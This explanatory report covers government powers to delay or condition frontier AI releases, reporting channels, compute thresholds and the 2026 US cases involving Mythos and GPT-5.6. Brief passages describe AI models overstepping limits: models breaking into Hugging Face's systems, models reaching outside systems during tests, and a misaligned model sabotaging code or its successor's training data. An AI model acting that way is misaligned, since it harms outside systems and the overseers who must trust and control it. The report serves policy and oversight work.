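# Government powers to delay or condition frontier AI releases, and channels for reporting safety concerns

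## What a release is and how a government can intervene in one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, which people use to write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each law that covers these models defines them differently. A release is when a developer makes a model available outside the company, whether to a few selected customers, to the public or as files that anyone can download.

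For years the developer alone chose when to release a model. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. By then, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress had proposed others. Powers to delay or condition a release are of little use to officials who do not know what a developer has built or how it behaves, so this report also covers the channels through which developers, employees and others report safety concerns.

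### From training to release

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The first users are usually the developer's staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term "internal deployment" for a system that does real work, but only inside the organisation that built it. Employees often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A company may also let the model read its private code, alter experimental code or start training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates roughly 90% of the code inside the company.

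Internal use of a model can begin well before its launch and continue afterwards. Anthropic said its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, in a statement quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines internally deployed models by the work they do, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, so a model still counts as internally deployed when outsiders can use it too.

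Some models then go through a limited preview, in which the developer picks the outside users. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos in 2026, at first giving access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions in biology, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

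Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as two versions of the same underlying model, with Mythos available to vetted security and life-science organisations and Fable carrying safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas. An official who wants to hold back the model therefore has to specify which version and from which users.

At general release, anyone with an account can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers under the developer's control, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards quickly or switch the service off. Other developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Alibaba's Qwen is an example, and RUSI calls it the most downloaded model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer can release an open-weight model without first offering a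 preview or a hosted service.

Legal definitions do not match these stages exactly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A preview for commercial partners would appear to meet that definition and use by staff would not, although both laws address internal use in separate provisions. The EU's AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper interpret as including at least some internal deployment.

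### What a government can still undo

| Stage | Who can use the model | What a government can still do | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | Require notice; ask for early tests | Very little, unless someone steals the weights |
| Internal deployment | Employees | Demand risk assessments; test the model; hold the release | Code, research and training data that the model has already produced |
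| Limited preview | Selected partners | Influence the choice of partners; require safeguards; end the preview | What the partners have learned or built |
| General release | Anyone with an account | Make the developer add safeguards or cut off some or all users | Outputs already in circulation, including any software flaws that users have found |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Penalise the developer; stop further official downloads | The copies |

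These are the points at which intervention is physically possible. Whether any law permits it is a separate matter.

Open-weight models are hard to control after release. A recall order to the developer does not affect copies on other people's machines, which may be in other countries, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Nearly all the useful decisions about these models therefore come before publication.

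The start of the process is harder to reverse than it looks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could insert exploitable flaws into code or corrupt its successor's training data. A government could block the first model's release and still face the consequences in its successor.

A limited preview is a convenient stage at which to intervene because the users are few and the developer knows who they are. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework that applies at roughly this stage. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

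### Four degrees of power

A government's power over a release can be of four degrees, from weakest to strongest:

- To be told: SB 53 obliges developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.
- To test: the EU AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act.
- To impose conditions: the White House asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to approved partners.
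- To forbid or recall: on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

An agency can hold one of these powers without holding the others. An agency with the right to test a model may find something alarming and still only be able to give advice. Another may be able to forbid a release without having tested the model, in which case it relies on someone else's account of the danger. Conditions fall between testing and prohibition, and can include a stronger safeguard, a shorter list of users, or continued monitoring after launch.

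### Requests, agreements, orders and approvals

The same power can come in different legal forms, and the form decides what happens when the company says no.

A request has no legal force, but developers can still face pressure to comply. RUSI argues that early-access status can give a developer an advantage in government procurement, and that a company that Washington has just designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. In practice, a request can look much like a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that customers needed clearance from the US government before they could use GPT-5.6, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the administration as giving a "green light" for the broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

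An agreement records terms that both sides have accepted, such as what officials may test and how they must protect it. The US government has tested frontier models under agreements since 2024, when it reached its first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI; both companies have since signed updated versions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This access depends on the developer remaining willing to give it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Britain's testing body would not get new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month.

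An order binds the company whether or not the company agrees. It needs a basis in statute, though the legislature may have passed that statute for another purpose. The Fable 5 letter, for example, relied on export control law. The company can challenge an order in court, but normally has to comply in the meantime.

Under a statutory approval requirement, a developer may not release a model until an agency consents, as with new medicines. A slow or understaffed agency therefore holds up the release, whereas if the government could only issue orders, the release would go ahead unless the agency acted. No US federal law required approval for a frontier model in December 2026, and the June executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would impose a partial version of an approval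 requirement by having the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems and prohibiting deployment by developers that did not comply.

Legal form also affects how much outsiders can check, because they cannot tell whether a particular request followed the rules if the rules are secret. RUSI contrasts the EU's powers, which rest on a published statute, with the American framework, which uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government sees first. The administration finalised that framework in August 2026 and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

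### The public bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical body within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined CAISI's existing partners. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

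The department's export control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. US export rules can treat disclosure to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so these controls can apply to internal deployment. The June order expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

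The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand information and documents, evaluate models, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. RUSI observes that developers hesitate to give the Office access because it is a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, is a government research body that tests models and studies their risks. It can see an unreleased model only if the developer consents.

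Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Another law firm, Davis Polk, says the office will share enforcement with the state Attorney General.

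### Why officials depend on developers and insiders

Once a model is released, evidence about it comes from many sources: users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper stress that internal deployment produces none of this evidence, and the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose. They compare AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

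Part of the problem is that a regulator often cannot compel a company to provide information until a law clearly applies to it. But to establish that the law applies, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how staff use it. Under the 2025 federal bill, officials could request code, training data and weights, but only from developers they already knew about. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

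For the largest developers this somewhat overstates the difficulty, since officials already know that OpenAI, for example, trains frontier models. But they lack information about particular models, such as whether one exists, whether staff already rely on it, and whether it has recently behaved strangely. Registration does not provide this information. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis, the RAISE Act requires large developers to identify themselves to the state but not to list their internal systems.

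Regular reporting helps up to a point. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries do not include the underlying test data, and the state cannot independently verify them. The law also requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively".

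Tests before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff working with the model saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A government tester who ran the same evaluations would presumably have missed these failures too, because noticing them depended on working with the model.

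Developers can let outsiders inspect their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They want developers to disclose far more about internal use of their models, but accept that publication could expose trade secrets or help an adversary or a misaligned model evade safeguards. They propose that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive details in confidence to regulators and trusted third parties, though developers would still write these disclosures themselves.

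An employee can contradict the company's account, and California protects some employees who do. An official deciding whether to delay a release may have no other source of information that is unedited by the company. But this source is unreliable, because the employee has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and, as Kwon and Casper note, accept a risk to their career even where the law offers protection.

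## Deciding which models are covered and getting notice of a launch

Before officials can test a model or ask a developer to wait, the law has to cover that model and somebody has to tell them it exists. Legislators in the EU, California and New York all started from the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this measure on the grounds that it combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate fairly easily. The developer can also estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

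### Where the laws draw the line

The unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication.

| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Developer's revenue | No test | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties | Same as California |
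| Capability | Equal to the most advanced models | No test | No test |
| Designation by officials | Yes, by the Commission | No | No |
| Binds from | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU also has a lower tier for general-purpose models, which generally covers any model trained with more than 10²³ operations that can produce language or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must supply documentation and have a copyright policy. Only providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate the models, secure them and notify the Commission.

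The two state laws (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) share most of their definitions. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together also exceed the revenue threshold, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more obligations.

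The revenue test spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a model as powerful as any and still have only the basic duties. The test also lags, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 becomes "large" in 2028. California's legislature acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

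The AI Act's capability test covers any model whose abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission treats this as a moving standard. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can therefore use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

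The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation is useful for unusual models that a formula would miss, but only if officials know about them.

The threshold in the US testing framework is classified. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory US vetting for models above a certain training volume and capability, but gives no figures for either.

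### How a capable model can fall below the line

For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which include the weights, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the weights. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations.

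The sizes below are invented, to show where models of different scale would fall.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | EU line (10²⁵) | California and New York line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Small | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

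Suppose the developer makes the small model by distillation, training it on the output of the very large one (the "teacher"). The small model may come close to the teacher on many tasks with 3% of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, but must count the compute used to generate any training data that isn't public. If the teacher generates two trillion of the training tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is then 7.6 × 10²⁴, still below the EU threshold.

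SB 53 and RAISE count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but neither mentions a teacher model. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version of RAISE applied to models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and to distilled models that cost more than $5 million. At the chip speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, the small model would need about two million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $6 million, so the original definition would have included the model, although the amended one does not.

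In the EU, the capability test could still bring the small model into the systemic-risk class. But under the guidelines, only compute currently triggers the duty to notify. The provider of a small model as capable as the best ones would have to assess the model's risks but would not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers a larger number of ordinary models each year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission can itself change the figure through a delegated act, a form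 of secondary legislation.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A definition based on compute lets developers tell in advance but is hard for outsiders to check, because the records are inside the company.

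### What a developer must file or publish before launch

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep counting compute, because later training adds to the same model's total.

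A notice can therefore arrive months before a launch, but it contains little information. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The Commission separately receives safety frameworks and model reports under its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The notice does not start a waiting period, and the provider can launch without a reply. A provider that fails to notify risks designation and a fine. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand an evaluation, restrict a model's access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An early notice gives officials time to consider using those powers.

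California and New York do not require advance notice of a launch. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model, can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

Every frontier developer's report has to give:

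- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date, the languages the model supports and the types of output it produces;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a biological weapon attack. The developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

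The framework is a separate document that a large developer must publish and follow. It must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, using thresholds the company chooses itself, and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment.

New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years. This requirement resembles a licence, but it does not depend on the safety of any model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

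Neither state law lets an authority stop a launch. Enforcement comes afterwards, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. So if a company commits in its framework to withholding models above a certain level of risk and then releases one, the state can sue. But the company can rewrite the commitment if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

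### The release bar that New York dropped

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing state approval, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court and sought penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts these penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

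Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The replacement has no bar on releases and sets penalties at their present, lower level. Legislators had earlier removed a requirement that large developers retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

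California had moved in the same direction. Its governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a less strict bill, in 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Hochul's objection was to the bill in general, but it applies well to the ban on release. There is no accepted way to measure the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties, so a developer would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to dangerous products, and a vague duty can still make a company careful. The ban was also the only part of the bill that directly addressed the release decision. Under the amended law, a large developer can find a serious risk, describe it accurately, follow its own framework and still release the model.

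### Models already in use inside the company

If a company's staff start using a new model on 5 January and the company launches it on 20 April, the transparency report required in California and New York need not appear until 20 April. Before then, each state would receive at most one confidential quarterly summary on internal use. If that summary arrives at the end of March, the company may already have used the model for twelve weeks to write code and help train the model's successor. In California, the developer can set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries by informing the state in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

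The EU notice would have come much earlier, probably before the main training run. But it would have contained a compute estimate and nothing about how staff were using the model or how it behaved.

Some models are never launched, so a developer has no launch to give notice of. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Officials would have learned nothing about that model from a duty to publish at release.

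It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to such models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and the Commission's guidance on early notice concerns developers who intend to place a model on the market. But the Commission's FAQ counts internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a chatbot's conversations for misuse might well qualify. It is harder to argue that a model qualifies if it only helps to design the next one.

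Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment, along with possible objections and exceptions. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The uncertainty is greatest for autonomous AI research, which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls one of the most consequential uses a company can make of its internal models.

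The right time for notice depends on the danger. If the worry is that customers will use a model for hacking or to make weapons, most of the risk begins at release, and officials would have time to test the model if they got a few weeks' warning rather than a report on launch day. If the worry is what the model does inside the company, officials need to hear when staff start to rely on it. New York could attempt to require this without a new statute, because RAISE allows its new office to consider additional reporting requirements. The office would first have to decide how much internal use should trigger a report, since RAISE, like SB 53, leaves "extensively" undefined.

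## Testing before release by agreement: the United States in 2026

In July 2023 several large AI developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models' safety and security. That October President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies training the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal officials have since relied on developers to show them unreleased models voluntarily. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes the Trump administration's approach as continuous with the 2023 commitments.

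### Two ways to show the government a model

By late 2026 a developer could have a model tested before release under an agreement with CAISI or through the framework that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for. The table summarizes the agreements from NIST's description of 5 May 2026 and the framework from the order's text in the Federal Register.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
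|---|---|---|
| Who gives access | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any developer that chooses to take part |
| Who receives it | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies | The federal government; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count |
| When | Before public release, and again afterwards | For up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model |
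| What officials test | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| After a bad result | "Voluntary product improvements" | No stated consequence |

CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret material they could not put on a company's servers.

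If the model does badly, the developer decides whether to fix the problem, add a safeguard, wait or launch anyway. NIST's announcement mentions no power to stop a launch. But the agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do, so CAISI's findings can reach agencies that, unlike CAISI, have powers over the company.

### The June executive order

Officials argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory the order should be, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump cancelled the release of one version and, more than a week later, signed a narrower one. The signed order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, Axios reported. Even so, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a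 turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after an initial period in which companies were fairly free to act as they chose.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing process. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

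Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to a group of banks on 1 October. Under the order, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold that the NSA's director determines.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access from 1 September, on terms that protect its confidential information and intellectual property.
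3. The developer and the officials together select the trusted partners who will get the model early.
4. The partners get the model on 1 October. The public gets it whenever the developer chooses, because the order sets no interval between the two.

The developer can decline to start this process or leave it at any point. Skadden advises companies to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

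The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the partners get access, not at the public launch. The order does not explain how to count them if a developer skips the preview and goes straight to general release. The next section covers the debate over whether the period is long enough.

The framework is also narrower than the CAISI agreements. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas with a compute threshold it could work that out in advance.

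An official who finds something alarming can do little under the order. Its main response to a model that is very good at hacking is to give defenders a head start. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates the patches. This is a sensible use of a preview if the model's safeguards are sound, but the order provides no way to delay public release while the developer strengthens weak ones.

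The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), limits only how officials can interpret section 3 and does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already hold by law. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against a model, and it did so with Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

Section 5 also rules out any right under the order that a party could enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could complain but could not enforce the order in court. A bank that officials left off the list of partners could not do so either.

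The administration finalised the framework in August but kept it secret, so it may contain rules on failed tests or missed deadlines that outsiders cannot see. Both delays described below happened before the framework existed.

### White House opposition to a wider Mythos preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to a small group of partners. The company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. In February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk, and Trump had told the government to "immediately cease" using its technology, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic was challenging these measures in court.

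Mythos renewed the government's interest in Anthropic's technology. The model could automate cyberattacks, which also made it valuable to defenders, and agencies across the government were "clamoring" for it, according to Axios. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by 16 April officials were negotiating to use Mythos while still trying to blacklist the company. Amodei went to the White House for a meeting the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and that Anthropic said it reflected the company's "ongoing commitment to engaging with the U.S. government".

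Less than two weeks later, White House officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to expand access to 70 companies. An administration official confirmed the objection on 29 April, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies for two reasons. The first was security. In the same week, Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model. The second was computing capacity. Officials worried that Anthropic could not serve the extra companies without hindering the government's own use of Mythos, a customer's concern that no safety test could resolve. In public, the White House said it was balancing innovation and security while cooperating with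 the private sector. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* described this as hard to reconcile with the government's conduct, since the NSA was using the model, the Pentagon opposed the company and the White House was courting it.

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. This was 34 days after the official confirmed the objection, and the expansion was more than twice the size of the one the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then or Anthropic had ignored it. The difference matters because, in the second case, a White House objection would have failed to stop a developer from expanding.

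### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has three models: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, which trades some power for efficiency; and Luna, which is built for speed. OpenAI had previewed the models to the government for about a month before launch, and Altman had discussed them at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected severe restrictions.

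On 24 June Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. By the next day it was public that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch.

The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI did not disclose the customers' names or what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A company outside the group therefore could not tell why officials had chosen others.

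*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits by 8 July and that OpenAI was due to release the models to everyone on 9 July. The restricted period was therefore due to last 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted in the memo.

The request may have delayed the release by less than that. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had already used 700,000 hours of graphics processor time attacking its own systems to find weaknesses, and that people would run two more weeks of tests before launch. If OpenAI would have run those tests anyway, the public would have waited about as long without the government's involvement. Officials did, however, decide which customers got the model before others.

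OpenAI and the government measured the danger differently. OpenAI found that Sol fell below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit, a way to break in through a software flaw, but did not produce a working one. The government compared GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's model. Axios' source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful.

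OpenAI agreed to the government's request to stage the release but made its reservations public. It said it had done so because the framework promised in the June order did not exist yet. It called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* cites a person familiar with the company's thinking in reporting that OpenAI "is not happy about this".

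After the limits ended, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, approval or clearance, saying that no such permission was necessary, Axios reported. The law did not require permission, but the official's account is harder to reconcile with the fact that the government had approved a list of customers one at a time.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

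In the autumn the administration turned to how companies control their models from day to day. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. On the same day Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

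Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
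- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer responds to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta earlier in the year that models had reached outside systems during tests. It applies during training, so it addresses risks from internal deployment that a test shortly before launch would come too late to prevent. But none of the layers gives the government access to a model or a say in its release. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

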